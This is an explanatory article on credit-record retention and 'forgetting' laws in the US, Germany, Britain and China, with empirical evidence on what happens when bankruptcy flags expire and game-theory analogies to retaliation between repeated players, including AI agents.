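# When bad records expire: credit files, forgetting and cooperation between AI agents

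## What does it mean for a bad record to expire?

A credit file is a history of one person's borrowing and repayment, which a company called a credit bureau compiles and sells to lenders. In most countries, the bureau must remove bad records from the file after a limited number of years, whether or not the person has become more likely to repay. Economists find these time limits odd because markets usually work better with more information, and here the state requires some of it to be removed.

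Suppose a woman loses her job and files for bankruptcy in March 2016. She uses Chapter 7, the procedure most individual filers choose. She gives up any property above the exemptions her state allows, and in return a court cancels most of her debts. U.S. Courts' *Discharge in Bankruptcy* puts the usual wait at about four months, so by July she is free of those debts. Her credit file now carries a bankruptcy mark, which every lender who pulls the file sees. By 2023 the missed payments from before the bankruptcy have dropped off the file, because they have a shorter time limit. The bankruptcy mark is removed in March 2026, ten years after she filed.

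Nothing else about her changed that day. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, made use of exactly this: the removal follows a preset legal schedule, so any jump in her credit comes from the missing mark and not from a new job or a better year. (There is a jump.)

An adverse record is a stored entry that lists someone as having defaulted, gone bankrupt, cheated or attacked. The flag is the mark that shows others the record exists, and the retention period is how long they may see it. The record and the flag do not always go together, as the Ohio case will show.

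### Files and scores

Lenders supply most of what is in a credit file. They report balances, credit limits and payment histories, and the file also lists debts in collection and public records such as bankruptcies and court judgments, according to *What is a credit report?* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Lenders, insurers, landlords, phone companies and, with the person's consent, employers read the file. It is therefore part of a shared register, a store of records about many parties that others consult before dealing with them, so a default at one bank matters at another bank the borrower has never dealt with.

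Few lenders read all this line by line. They rely on a credit score instead. CFPB's *What is a credit score?* defines this as a prediction of credit behaviour, computed from the file by a formula. Most scores run from 300 to 850, and the inputs usually include whether the person has had a bankruptcy and how long ago. The best-known score in the United States is FICO's. The formula can use only what is in the file, so once the flag is gone, the woman in Ohio gets the same score as someone with an otherwise identical file who never went bankrupt. This can affect her even if she applies for nothing because, as Musto explains, American card issuers screen files in bulk and post firm offers to whoever meets their criteria.

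### Forgiving and forgetting

Forgiving the borrower cancelled her debt. Forgetting, ten years later, stopped other people from seeing that she had failed to pay it. *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2014) studies the difference between the two.

American law handles forgiving and forgetting separately, and each binds different people. The discharge forgives by barring her old creditors from ever again suing, calling or writing to her about the debts it covers, which exclude child support and most student loans, among others. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs forgetting, and it binds the credit bureaus. Forgiving has the older and simpler rationale. CFPB's *Quarterly Consumer Credit Trends* (2019) gives bankruptcy law two purposes, relief for the honest debtor and an orderly division of the debtor's assets among creditors. Neither obviously requires hiding the bankruptcy from the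 next lender, so forgetting needs a separate justification.

For most of the decade she is forgiven, but the record remains. The reverse also happens. In Britain, a court judgment for an unpaid debt leaves the public register after six years, so other lenders no longer see the debt. The debtor still owes it, and Registry Trust's *The Ultimate Guide to County Court Judgments* notes that a creditor can sometimes still enforce the judgment.

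### Four ways for a record to go

Strictly, "expiry" means that a record is completely removed from view on a set date. The American bankruptcy flag works this way. It is removed on schedule whether the borrower has saved carefully for ten years or is about to default again.

With decay, a record gradually loses weight as it ages. The speed is usually stated as a half-life, the time in which the weight halves. With a half-life of two years, an entry counts for half its original weight after two years, a quarter after four and about 3 percent after ten. Credit scores also give older entries less weight, though not necessarily with a constant half-life. According to myFICO's consumer page *Chapter 7 & 13*, a collection five years old hurts a score much less than one five months old. An American credit file thus combines both mechanisms, since an entry decays before it is deleted, and the decay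 reduces the effect of the deletion. When missed payments from the Great Recession began dropping off files after seven years, scores rose only modestly, and FICO suspected this was partly because the old entries already counted for little.

Removal can also depend on what the person does. According to Registry Trust, the non-profit company that keeps the British register, an entry is removed if the debtor pays in full within one calendar month of the judgment and proves it to the court. If the debtor pays in full later, the entry is marked "satisfied" but normally stays for the full six years. This gives people a strong reason to pay in the first month and a much weaker one afterwards, though some lenders accept satisfied judgments and turn down unsatisfied ones.

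Lastly, a law can hide a record without destroying it, and much of what is called expiry works this way. The relevant section of the U.S. Code limits what bureaus may put in a report, but it exempts reports for loans of $150,000 or more, life insurance of $150,000 or more, and jobs paying $75,000 or more. Congress last raised those thresholds in 1996, and an ordinary mortgage now often exceeds the first. The exemptions only make sense if bureaus may keep the old entries. Copies survive elsewhere too. Bankruptcy courts offer case information online to anyone with an account, for a fee per page. The ten-year limit only stops the bureau from telling third parties, so a bank that lost money in the woman's bankruptcy may, on Musto's reading of the law, turn her down twelve years later based on its own records.

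A legislature can also leave the record visible and restrict its use. American employers may not dismiss someone solely because of a bankruptcy, even if they know about it. That approach depends on catching people who break the rule, whereas hiding a record from lenders prevents them from acting on it in the first place.

### What it costs to hide a flag

To see who pays when a bad record expires, suppose a lender has 100 applicants who each want to borrow $1,000 for a year. Ninety have clean files, and each of them has a 2 percent chance of defaulting. The other ten went bankrupt long ago, and each has a 20 percent chance. Anyone who defaults repays nothing, the lender pays nothing for the money it lends, and competition keeps its profit at zero.

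While the flags are visible, the lender charges each clean borrower about $20 (1,000 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1,020) and each flagged borrower $250 (1,000 ÷ 0.80 = 1,250). Once the flags disappear, the lender cannot tell the groups apart, expects 96.2 repayments out of 100, and charges everyone about $40. Treating parties alike because the information that distinguishes them is missing is called pooling. The ten former bankrupts save about $210 each, and the other ninety each pay nearly $20 more to cover it.

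Some of the ninety good borrowers may leave because of this. Suppose half of them could borrow the money from a relative for $30. Once they leave, the lender expects 52.1 repayments from the 55 who remain and has to raise the charge to about $56, which gives more good borrowers a reason to go. This harm is called adverse selection, and it occurs when one side of a market cannot tell good partners from bad ones. In the worst case, the good borrowers keep leaving until only bad ones remain.

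Moral hazard is a different problem, which concerns what borrowers do rather than who they are. People are tempted to take less care when they bear less of the cost of failure. As the American Economic Association's *Are credit histories too revealing?* (2015) explains, a lender cannot tell a borrower who had bad luck from one who did not try very hard, and takes the loss either way. In the earlier example, suppose the ninety borrowers' 2 percent chance of default depends on care, such as keeping some savings and taking extra shifts. Care costs each borrower $50, counting everything except the effect on her record, and without it her chance of default is 10 percent. If a flag would cost her $1,000 in more expensive credit over the years, lowering her chance of default by 8 percentage points saves her $80 on average, so she takes care. If a shorter retention period reduces the cost of the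 flag to $500, care saves her only $40, so she stops. If all ninety do the same, the lender expects 89 repayments out of 100 and the pooled charge rises from $40 to about $124.

No lender would forget the flags voluntarily. A lender that could still see them while its rivals could not would offer the clean borrowers $25, take all of them, and leave the rivals with the rest. Elul and Gottardi conclude that regulation has to require forgetting.

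### Dealing with the same party again

In lending, the lender bears most of the risk. Where each side can hurt the other, the standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version made famous by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The same dilemma arises with any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. If the players expect to meet again, though, each can respond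 to a defection in a later round, and cooperating can become the self-interested choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised in 2025) calls the probability of another round the "shadow of the future". As that probability rises, a quick defection becomes less worthwhile.

Strategies for the repeated game differ in how long they keep a record. GRIM cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever, so its retention period never ends. Tit for tat copies the other player's last move, so its retention period is a single round.

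Even players with a one-round memory can get into feuds once they can make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and the first defects by accident. Next round the second player retaliates, while the first copies the second's last move and cooperates. The round after that, they swap roles. They keep alternating until another accident, which may restore cooperation or lead them both to defect. The original mistake soon drops out of both players' memories, but the feud continues because each retaliation creates a new record to retaliate against. Over a long enough game, however rare the mistakes, each player averages a quarter of R + P + S + T, which is 2.25 points a round here instead of 3.

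Grudge lock-in is a state in which old offences, or mistakes recorded as offences, keep retaliation going indefinitely. Game theorists have mostly addressed it with forgiveness. A player using a strategy called generous tit for tat sees every defection but leaves a fixed share of them unpunished.

### Three pulls on the retention period

Deterrence, which means preventing misconduct by making people expect to lose from having it on record, is a reason for a long period. Each extra year of the flag makes default more costly, and in the invented example people took care when the flag cost them $1,000 but not when it cost $500. Opponents of forgetting made this argument in Congress during the debate over the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They also argued that honest borrowers would end up subsidising dishonest ones, which corresponds to the extra $20 above.

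Redemption is the return of a party with an adverse record to normal dealings, and it pulls toward a date that the party can live to see and still use. The law's supporters in Congress said that without a fresh start the stigmatised person could not go on as a productive member of society. Elul and Gottardi turn this into a point about incentives. A borrower whom every lender has shut out for good has no credit standing left to protect. Give her back a decent reputation and she has something to lose again, so the forgetting that weakens her incentives before a default can strengthen them afterwards. Redemption can put up with years of visibility, provided they end. (The supporters also argued that computers had limited storage, which has not aged well.)

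Grudge lock-in is a stronger reason for a short memory than redemption is, and a distant expiry date does little to solve it. Ten years of retaliation is a disaster even if the record expires in the eleventh. Very short retention can fail too if reprisals count as new offences, as the tit-for-tat players show. So besides the length of retention, it also matters whether a doubtful entry or an act of retaliation counts as much as an unprovoked attack. Credit files offer little guidance on that, because a bank that turns someone down gets no bad record for it and the applicant can't retaliate. The evidence from credit markets is mainly about deterrence and redemption.

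Software agents built on language models raise the same problem, since they can deal with one another repeatedly and keep logs of every past move until somebody deletes them. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found in experiments that such agents tended to cooperate less as they saw more of their shared history, and that a few bad early rounds could trap them in retaliation.

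## How long may a default stay on file?

Elul and Gottardi reported that 113 countries had credit bureaus in January 2007 and that over 90 percent of those countries limited how long a bureau could show a default. That count is nearly twenty years old and does not separate short limits from long ones.

How long a default stays on file also depends on when the count starts. Two countries can both allow seven years and still treat a borrower very differently if one counts from when she stops paying and the other from when she pays off the debt.

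### Seven and ten years in the United States

Under section 605 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bankruptcy may stay on file for ten years from the court's order for relief, which for people who file voluntarily is the day they file. Most other negative entries may stay for seven years, including debts that a lender has written off or sent to a collector. Civil judgments and arrest records may also stay for seven years, or until the legal deadline for bringing a case passes, if that is later.

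For a debt in collection, the seven-year period starts 180 days after the beginning of the delinquency that led to the collection. Suppose a man stops paying his credit card in January 2020 and never catches up. His seven years start around the end of June 2020 and end in mid-2027. If the bank sells the debt to a collector in 2024, the end date doesn't change, because it depends on when he fell behind. Congress added this provision in 1996. The older text only required that the account "antedate the report" by seven years, which left the age of a debt open to dispute if it had been transferred several times.

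Paying doesn't move the date either. Whether he pays in full in 2021 or never pays, the entry comes off his file in mid-2027, so the retention period gives him no reason to settle. A paid tax lien (the government's claim on the property of someone who owes tax) is an exception, because its seven years run from the day of payment. Another is a veteran's medical debt. Under a 2018 law, the national bureaus must leave it out once the veteran has paid or settled it, even if it went to collection, provided they know what kind of debt it is.

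Congress has shortened the time some records may stay on file and lengthened it for others. A 1978 amendment reduced the limit for bankruptcies, which had been fourteen years. The act also used to limit the reporting of criminal convictions to seven years after release, parole or the end of the case, but Congress removed that limit in 1998. A bureau may therefore report a conviction forever, though it must eventually drop an arrest. It is hard to think of one theory of redemption that would explain both changes.

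Inflation has also changed the rule. The exemptions for large loans and well-paid jobs use fixed dollar amounts, and until 1996 the thresholds were a loan of $50,000 and a salary of $20,000. A loan of $50,000 in 1970 corresponds to more than $400,000 today, but the current threshold is $150,000. The loan exemption therefore covers many more ordinary borrowers than it did at the start, although nobody voted to extend it to them.

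### What Congress argued about

The arguments over fresh starts, deterrence and subsidies from honest borrowers come from the hearings and debates of 1969 and 1970, which Elul and Gottardi summarise. Supporters of a time limit also argued that old information might be less reliable. Opponents also argued that forgetting would make fraud easier, because lenders would find it harder to spot the worst risks, and that lenders would tighten their standards for everyone in response.

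Reliability is a weak reason for a ban. If a nine-year-old default predicts little, lenders can give it little weight, as credit scores already do. A ban matters only when the old entry still predicts something and lenders would use it. The case for a ban therefore rests mainly on the value of a fresh start, which has to outweigh whatever lenders and other borrowers lose. The worry about tighter standards is more serious, because it implies that the law could hurt the people it is supposed to help. Congress had little evidence in 1970 on whether it would.

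The exemptions look like a concession to the opponents. The bureau may show a lender everything on file when the lender has a lot at stake. The act also does not restrict a lender's own files.

### Germany before the courts stepped in

European law has no equivalent of the American list. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets no fixed period for keeping credit data. Bureaus rely on Article 6(1)(f), which allows a company to process personal data without consent if it needs them for a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. How long a default may stay on file therefore depends on how these interests are weighed, and two courts can reach different answers.

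Germany's dominant credit bureau is Schufa, a private company that holds data on more than 69 million people. German law used to provide for a three-year retention period, but that provision lapsed when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The bureaus' trade association then wrote the same period into its own code of conduct, which data protection authorities approved.

At the end of a German personal insolvency, a court can discharge the remaining debts, and the public insolvency register shows the discharge for six months. Schufa copied these entries and kept them for three years. Several people who had been through insolvency complained to the data protection commissioner, who declined to act. They then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

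That court ruled on 7 December 2023, in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22, that a private bureau may not keep a discharge on file longer than the public register does. A press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains the reasoning. A discharge is meant to let someone re-enter economic life, which the court called a matter of "existential importance" to the person, but lenders treat it as a bad sign. The German legislature had weighed these interests and set the limit at six months. After that, the debtor's interests prevail and the bureau must delete the entry as soon as possible. The judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Schufa could hold a parallel copy during those six months.

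This is a strong statement of the case for redemption, but it relies heavily on a deadline the legislature had already set. The court held that a private copy of a record must not be kept past the deadline for the public one. It did not work out how long a discharge stays informative or how long a debtor should have to wait.

### Three small debts in Cologne

Most people who pay late never go through insolvency proceedings, and the next dispute was about ordinary unpaid bills. 2B Advice's *Schufa ruling* (2025) describes a man who owed €150, €428.27 and €160.99 and paid off the debts between December 2020 and December 2022. Schufa kept all three on file after he had paid. According to heise online's *Credit data storage*, Schufa told companies that asked about him that his risk of default was "very critical".

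He sued in November 2023. Schufa deleted the entries while the case was running, which left only his claim for at least €1,500 in damages and his legal costs. The regional court in Bonn dismissed the claim, but on 10 April 2025 the appeal court in Cologne awarded him €500.

The Cologne court based its argument on another public list, the debtor register, which warns businesses about people who cannot or will not pay. Under the German code of civil procedure, an entry must be deleted from the register once the debtor proves that the creditor has received the full amount. The judges reasoned that it would be contradictory for the state to delete its record of a debt on payment while a private company kept one for three more years. They therefore extended the EU court's ruling to require a bureau to delete a default promptly after the debtor pays. The approved code of conduct was no defence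 for Schufa, because a code cannot make unlawful processing lawful.

If followed consistently, this would have given Germany one of the world's shortest retention periods for settled debts and given debtors a very strong reason to pay. But the day after settling, a borrower who habitually paid two years late would have looked the same as one who had always paid on time.

Other courts had been ruling the other way, and in August 2025 Munich's higher regional court (OLG), which hears appeals, directly criticized Cologne's reasoning. OLG München's *Geltendmachung eines Anspruchs auf Löschung von Daten einer Wirtshaftsauskunftei* (2025) concerned a man who had taken almost six years to pay a debt that began at €462.89 and had also been through personal insolvency. The judges called it unrealistic to think that businesses lose all interest in a debtor's history once he has paid in full. They also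 thought the debtor register was a poor model, because a wide range of people may consult it for many purposes and the legislature therefore had to choose one early deletion date that would be fair in every case. Schufa gives information to a smaller group, mostly companies about to extend credit, which have more reason to know. The court added that the information also protects the debtor by stopping him from taking on more debt than he can repay.

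The Munich court relied partly on figures from Schufa, including a paper by the accounting firm KPMG. According to the passage the court quotes, people whose defaults would no longer show under a six-month limit, but would under a three-year one, are ten times as likely to have a new payment failure. For a two-year limit, the figure is eight times. These figures deserve some caution, because the passage doesn't make the comparison group clear and Schufa was a party to the case. Both sides agreed, however, that the risk is higher after a default and falls with time.

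Even taken at face value, the figures do not support a limit of three years in particular. If old defaults still predict new ones that strongly after two years, they probably have some predictive value after four, and a bureau interested only in prediction would never delete them. The three-year limit therefore needs another justification. The Munich judges' reason was roughly that, after three years, one can assume the debtor's finances have settled. That is a judgment about when a person deserves to be treated normally again, which may be sensible but can't be derived from the risk data.

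### The Federal Court of Justice looks at where the data came from

On 18 December 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the Cologne ruling and sent the case back, mainly because of where the data came from. The EU court had wanted to stop a bureau from getting round a register's deletion date by keeping its own copy for longer. Schufa had received the three debts directly from the creditors, not from a register, so there was no earlier deletion date to get round and the EU court's reasoning did not apply.

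The judges went on to say that a bureau may use standard periods as long as it leaves room for individual cases, and that the current code of conduct generally strikes a fair balance. Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026), a law firm's briefing for businesses, sets out the periods. A bureau may keep a default for up to three years after the debtor settles it. The period falls to 18 months if three conditions hold:

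- no creditor has reported another default;
- the person does not appear in the public registers of debtors or insolvencies;
- the debtor settled the claim within 100 days of the report to the bureau.

As heise online explains, the shorter period exists because even reliable people sometimes overlook an invoice. Unlike a rule that only counts years, this one deletes the record of a probable oversight sooner than the record of a pattern of missed payments.

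Because the rule depends on the source of an entry, two records of the same debt can be kept for different lengths of time. An unpaid debt can appear both in the public debtor register and in a creditor's report to Schufa. When the debtor pays, the register entry is deleted and any copy of it must be too, but the creditor's report can stay for three years. A lender learns much the same thing from either. The source of an entry doesn't show how risky the person is or how much he has changed, so the distinction works better as a reading of the EU judgment than as a theory of when records should be forgotten.

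It also means that a man who paid a €150 bill too late can have the default on file for three years after paying, while someone whose debts a court cancelled has a clear file six months after the discharge. Munich had already offered a reason for this difference. The discharge comes only after three years of good conduct, so the insolvent person has done most of his waiting beforehand. He also comes out with no old debts, so a lender can judge him fairly well from his income. This is reasonable, but it does little to justify the longer wait for the man with the €150 bill, who may have no other debts either.

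A debtor can still ask for less than the standard period by showing special circumstances that give his interest in deletion far more than the usual weight. Five days after the federal ruling, OLG Nürnberg rejected one debtor's arguments for this in *Speicherfristen für erledigte Zahlungsstörungen bei Wirtschaftsauskunfteien* (2025). He had settled two long-overdue debts in March 2024, wanted to buy a home, and did not want lenders to see him as an unreliable debtor. The judges replied that practically everyone with a default wants these things, so they could not count as exceptional. He also said that the debts came from careless decisions when he was young and earning little, and that he now had a stable income and better habits. The judges found this too vague, and too soon after he had paid.

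In the Nuremberg judges' view, a debtor might qualify if he was otherwise solvent, missed payments because his own customer unexpectedly failed to pay him, and quickly put things right. That example involves bad luck, and reform seems to count for much less. In Germany, then, debtors nearly always have to wait for the standard period to end before their record is cleared. This system is cheap to run, since a bureau with tens of millions of files can hardly assess everyone's character, but it means that a debtor who has changed mostly has to wait like everybody else.

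The German clock has one clear advantage over the American one. It gives debtors a reason to settle early, because each month of delay keeps the record on file a month longer. If the man who stopped paying his card in January 2020 settles in January 2021, his record goes in January 2024 under the German three-year rule, while the American entry stays until mid-2027. If he settles only in January 2026, the German record lasts until January 2029.

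### The records Schufa did not delete

In July 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that Schufa had been keeping expired entries in a separate database. According to Ernicke's *Schufa*, the company uses them to calculate what score a person would have had at an earlier date and check whether it would have predicted the trouble that followed. Banks and other customers can use these tests to see how well the score performs. Schufa says that the practice is lawful and that the old entries do not affect anyone's current score.

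The privacy group noyb sent Schufa a cease-and-desist letter in August 2026, arguing that the GDPR requires actual deletion and that Schufa has merely hidden the data from the people concerned, who do not see the old entries even when they ask for a copy of their file. Critics also fear that a company running such a test could learn about a customer's past difficulties. Schufa has said it will defend the database in court, according to MLex's *Schufa defends controversial credit database despite Noyb allegations* (2026). Hesse's data protection authority, which supervises Schufa, was examining the matter in July.

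A bureau that destroys every old default cannot easily check whether its score works, and a bad score harms borrowers too. Keeping old defaults in a sealed archive would leave the debtor's fresh start intact, but the debtor has to trust that the archive stays sealed. Schufa weakened its case by leaving the archive out of the copies of their data it sent people. American law avoids this argument by limiting what a bureau may report but not what it may keep.

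### China hides small debts that people have repaid

The limits described so far apply to each record as it ages, but a government can also clear many records at once, as Chile did in 2012. China's central bank, which runs the national credit database, has done this for records of small overdue debts. *Q&As on the Notice of the People's Bank of China* lists four conditions. The record must be a personal one in the central bank's own database, and the missed payment must date from between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2025. No single overdue amount may exceed 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), and the borrower must have repaid in full by 31 March 2026.

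Nobody has to apply, because the system finds the eligible records itself. The central bank warns that anyone who charges a fee for the service is a fraudster. Records disappeared from view on 1 January 2026 for people who had repaid by the end of November 2025. For people who repaid later, the records stayed visible until the end of the month after repayment. The Q&A includes no estimate of how many people qualify.

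The Chinese scheme goes further than deleting the default from the credit report. It resets the repayment status to "normal" and the overdue amount to zero, so a lender sees an account with no sign of past trouble. It is also more generous than the German 18-month rule to people with several small lapses. They can have all of them hidden because the Chinese cap applies to each amount separately, whereas in Germany a second default rules a person out.

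A one-off amnesty is less likely to weaken deterrence than a recurring one. The Q&A is dated 22 December 2025, when only the last few days of the eligible period remained, so hardly anyone could have defaulted in order to benefit. People who still owed money had three months to repay and clear their names. But if borrowers come to expect another amnesty, they may worry less about small defaults now, and calling the scheme "one-off" helps only as long as they believe it.

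The table puts these rules side by side, together with Britain's for court judgments.

| Record | How long others may see it | When the clock starts | What changes the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: bankruptcy | 10 years | Order for relief, usually the filing date | No limit for reports on large loans, large life insurance policies or well-paid jobs |
| US: debt in collection or written off | 7 years | 180 days after the delinquency began | Same exemptions; payment makes no difference |
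| US: civil judgment | 7 years, or the limitation period if longer | Entry of the judgment | Same exemptions |
| US: criminal conviction | No limit | – | – |
| Germany: insolvency discharge copied from the public register | 6 months at most | Publication in the register | A court may require earlier deletion |
| Germany: settled default reported by a creditor | Up to 3 years | Settlement of the debt | 18 months for a single default settled within 100 days, with no public register entry; less in special circumstances |
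| UK: court judgment | 6 years | Date of the judgment | Removal if the debtor pays in full within one month |
| China: small overdue debts from 2020 to 2025 | Hidden by the end of the month after repayment, from January 2026 | Full repayment, by 31 March 2026 | At most 10,000 yuan for each overdue amount |

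## What happens to people whose record is erased?

Borrowers who get a bankruptcy flag have often just lost a job, got divorced or run up hospital bills, and any of these could explain why they find it hard to borrow afterwards. Comparing people with and without a flag therefore reveals little about the effect of the flag itself. Studying what happens when the flag is removed avoids this problem, because the removal date is set in advance.

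Between the ninth year and the tenth, though, she has also had another year to recover. People find work and pay down debts, so their credit often improves even if no flag is removed. A study therefore needs a comparison group that goes through the same year without losing a flag, and the reliability of its results depends on how good that group is.

### Who gained when the flag went

Musto used two sets of credit files from Experian, one of the three national credit bureaus in the United States. The first covered 44,353 people who had a Chapter 7 flag in July 1994 and 20,000 who had none. It included their files every three months until April 1996 and once more in September 1997. The second covered 100,642 people every month from March 1997 to March 2000. Only 2,092 had a Chapter 7 flag at the start, but these files show the month in which each flag disappeared.

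Musto used the first set to compare each former bankrupt's file with the same person's file a year later. Some people passed the ten-year mark during that year and lost their flags. Others were only four or five years past their bankruptcies and kept their flags, so their progress shows how much former bankrupts ordinarily recover in a year.

He measured progress by rank, so a former bankrupt at the 45th percentile had a higher FICO score than 45 percent of the people without flags. Those who started the year between the 40th and 50th percentiles, which is high for a former bankrupt, moved past another 19 percent of the people without flags when their own flags were removed. Later papers have sometimes misreported this as a 19 percent rise in credit scores, which would mean a gain of more than 120 points for someone with a score of 650.

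The table shows how far people moved up in the seventh and tenth years, beyond the usual yearly change for someone with a similar score.

| Percentile at the start of the year | Extra movement in year 7 | Extra movement in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1.4 | 0.4 (could be chance) |
| 10 to 20 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 to 30 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 30 to 40 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 to 50 | –0.7 (could be chance) | 19.3 |

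The two columns run in nearly opposite directions because the law sets different deletion dates for different entries. In the seventh year, the bureau removes the missed payments and written-off debts that surrounded the bankruptcy. That helps people with many bad entries but not those whose only serious blemish is the bankruptcy. In the tenth year, the bureau removes the bankruptcy, which matters most to people whose files are otherwise good. It is hard to think of anything other than these deletions that would produce both patterns.

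Lenders responded quickly. People who started the tenth year between the 33rd and 50th percentiles saw their card limits rise by $1,796 more than usual that year. (In the introduction, Musto rounds this to $1,800 and applies it to the narrower group from the 40th percentile up.) People in the next group down, from about the 17th percentile to the 33rd, gained $1,066 in the tenth year and another $1,627 in the eleventh. Both groups also opened about one extra card for every four people in the tenth year. In the monthly files, the new cards began to appear about six months after the flag disappeared.

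People in the bottom sixth of the score range gained almost nothing when their bankruptcies expired, because lenders could still see the other problems in their files. They made up 28 percent of those reaching the ten-year mark. Expiry therefore gave a second chance mainly to people who had already rebuilt their credit, which is probably what a legislator who believed in redemption would have wanted.

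### Did the extra credit do them harm?

Musto's other finding is less encouraging. He compared 2,888 people who had lost their flags by April 1996 with the 20,000 who had no flag in July 1994, adjusting for both groups' July 1994 scores. Those scores took the bankruptcies into account. If the formula had weighed them correctly and the extra credit did no harm, the former bankrupts should have done about as well afterwards as other people with the same score.

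People whose bankruptcies were erased eventually did worse than their starting credit scores predicted. Their scores were 6 points higher than predicted in April 1996 but 8 points lower by September 1997. By then, they also owed $8,208 more than predicted and were more likely to be at least 30 days late on a debt. Musto concluded that hiding the bankruptcies had led lenders to give these people too much credit, and that some of them got into trouble with it.

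This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the initial jump because it now compares the former bankrupts with people who had no flag to lose. If FICO's formula was a little too lenient about old bankruptcies, the former bankrupts would have fallen behind even with their flags still in place. The monthly files, which might have settled the timing, contain only 96 people who could be followed for two years. Their scores were 10 points lower than predicted after 18 months, but the gap after 24 months was smaller and could have been due to chance.

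Later studies with much larger samples have not found the reversal. In *The Marginal Propensity to Consume over the Business Cycle*, Gross, Notowidigdo and Wang (2020) studied the same ten-year removal in a sample of more than 160,000 people who lost their flags between 2004 and 2011. They found that card limits rose by $778 and balances by $290 in the following year. In a 2018 draft, Gross and colleagues described the rise in scores as "immediate and persistent".

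*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) has a better comparison group. Instead of Chapter 7, Americans can file under Chapter 13, which lets them keep most of their property if they repay part of what they owe over three to five years. The ten-year limit applies to both kinds, but all three national bureaus choose to remove a completed Chapter 13 case seven years after filing. People who used Chapter 13 therefore lose their flags three years earlier than people who used Chapter 7. The two groups' scores had been rising in parallel until the Chapter 13 flags were removed.

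Dobbie and colleagues followed about 300,000 people in files from Equifax, another national bureau. Credit scores rose by 9 points, on an average of 594, in the quarter when the bankruptcy flag disappeared. The advantage shrank to about 2 points by the third year but did not turn negative. The comparison can't extend much beyond that, because the Chapter 7 flags then start to disappear too.

The claim that erasing a bankruptcy makes people worse borrowers rests mostly on Musto's smaller samples and now looks doubtful. But former bankrupts are still riskier than their credit scores suggest. Dobbie and colleagues compared people who had just lost a flag with people who had the same credit score but had never gone bankrupt. Over the next three years, the former bankrupts were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card than the others, 19.3 percent of whom did. For mortgages,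 the gap was 11.1 points on a base of about 12 percent. The old flag still contained information about risk that lenders could no longer see, and other borrowers may have had to pay for that.

### More credit, but no more work

People borrowed more after losing their flags. After three years, their card limits were $1,328 higher than they would otherwise have been, an increase of almost half, and their balances were $781 higher. Dobbie and colleagues found that the share with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points in the first year, from 41 percent. That gain came entirely from people who lost their flags between 2008 and 2011. Before the financial crisis, mortgage lenders were so willing to lend to people with damaged credit that removing the flag made no difference.

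Many Americans think a bad credit file can also keep them from getting a job. In one survey that Dobbie and colleagues cite, 52 percent said employers typically use credit scores when deciding whom to hire. Employers usually get a version of the report without a score. If a bad file does make it harder to get hired, removing the flag should help people find work.

To test this, the researchers matched bankruptcy filings to Social Security Administration tax records on wages and self-employment, which gave them a sample of 3.5 million people aged 30 to 54. Three years after the flag was removed, the share of Chapter 13 filers in wage work was 0.2 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison group, a difference small enough to be chance. The data rule out a gain of more than 0.4 points in employment or 0.4 percent in earnings. Dobbie and colleagues called this a "precise zero"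 in a 2016 draft, but used the more cautious phrase "economically small" in later versions.

Because an average effect of zero can hide gains for some people, the researchers split the sample by sex, race, age and state into 384 groups. They found about as many significant results as chance would produce. Removing the flag made no difference to employment in the years before the 2008 crisis or in the slump that followed. People without a job seemed slightly more likely to find one, but that result changed with the method, and the groups being compared had not followed parallel trends beforehand.

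Wages didn't rise, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that two effects cancelled out. Employers might have been keener to hire people with clean files, while those people, now able to borrow, might have felt less need to work. Employers would then have been competing for fewer willing workers, which should have pushed wages up.

Dobbie and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that an old bankruptcy predicts little about job performance. They compared people who started a new job just after a bankruptcy flag came off their credit report with people who had never filed and who started in the same industry at similar pay. Three years later, about 35 percent of those who had never filed were still in the same job, and the figure for the former bankrupts was within a percentage point of that. The hidden flag predicted almost nothing about whether people stayed in their jobs,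 though the same kind of flag predicted missed mortgage payments well.

Keeping a job is a crude measure of doing it well, and it might not reassure an employer worried about theft. The test also leaves out anyone employers turned away. But a 2010 survey of employers by the Society for Human Resource Management points to the same conclusion. Among firms that ran credit checks, only 2 percent ran them at the first screening and 58 percent waited until after making an offer. Four in five had hired someone whose report contained negative information. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, one of the researchers, told Yale Alumni Magazine that for potential employers a flag is "just not a big deal".

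### A computer upgrade in Sweden

Having a bad record erased seems to have mattered a lot in Sweden. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) studies a small change in how the country's credit registries deleted old defaults. A Swede who fails to pay a loan, a tax bill or sometimes a phone bill gets an entry called an arrear, and a flag stays at the top of her credit report until her last arrear is deleted. The law required the registries to delete each arrear after three years. Until October 2003, however, they deleted expired arrears only once a year, on 31 December, so a default from February stayed visible for almost four years. The registries then upgraded their computers and began deleting each arrear exactly three years after it was recorded.

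Someone who defaulted on 1 February 2000 had a flag for three years and eight months, until the new system started and cleared the backlog. Someone who defaulted on 1 February 2001 had one for exactly three years. Neither could have planned for this, because the government announced the change only in 2003. Two people who defaulted in November 2000 and November 2001 would both have had their flags for three years.

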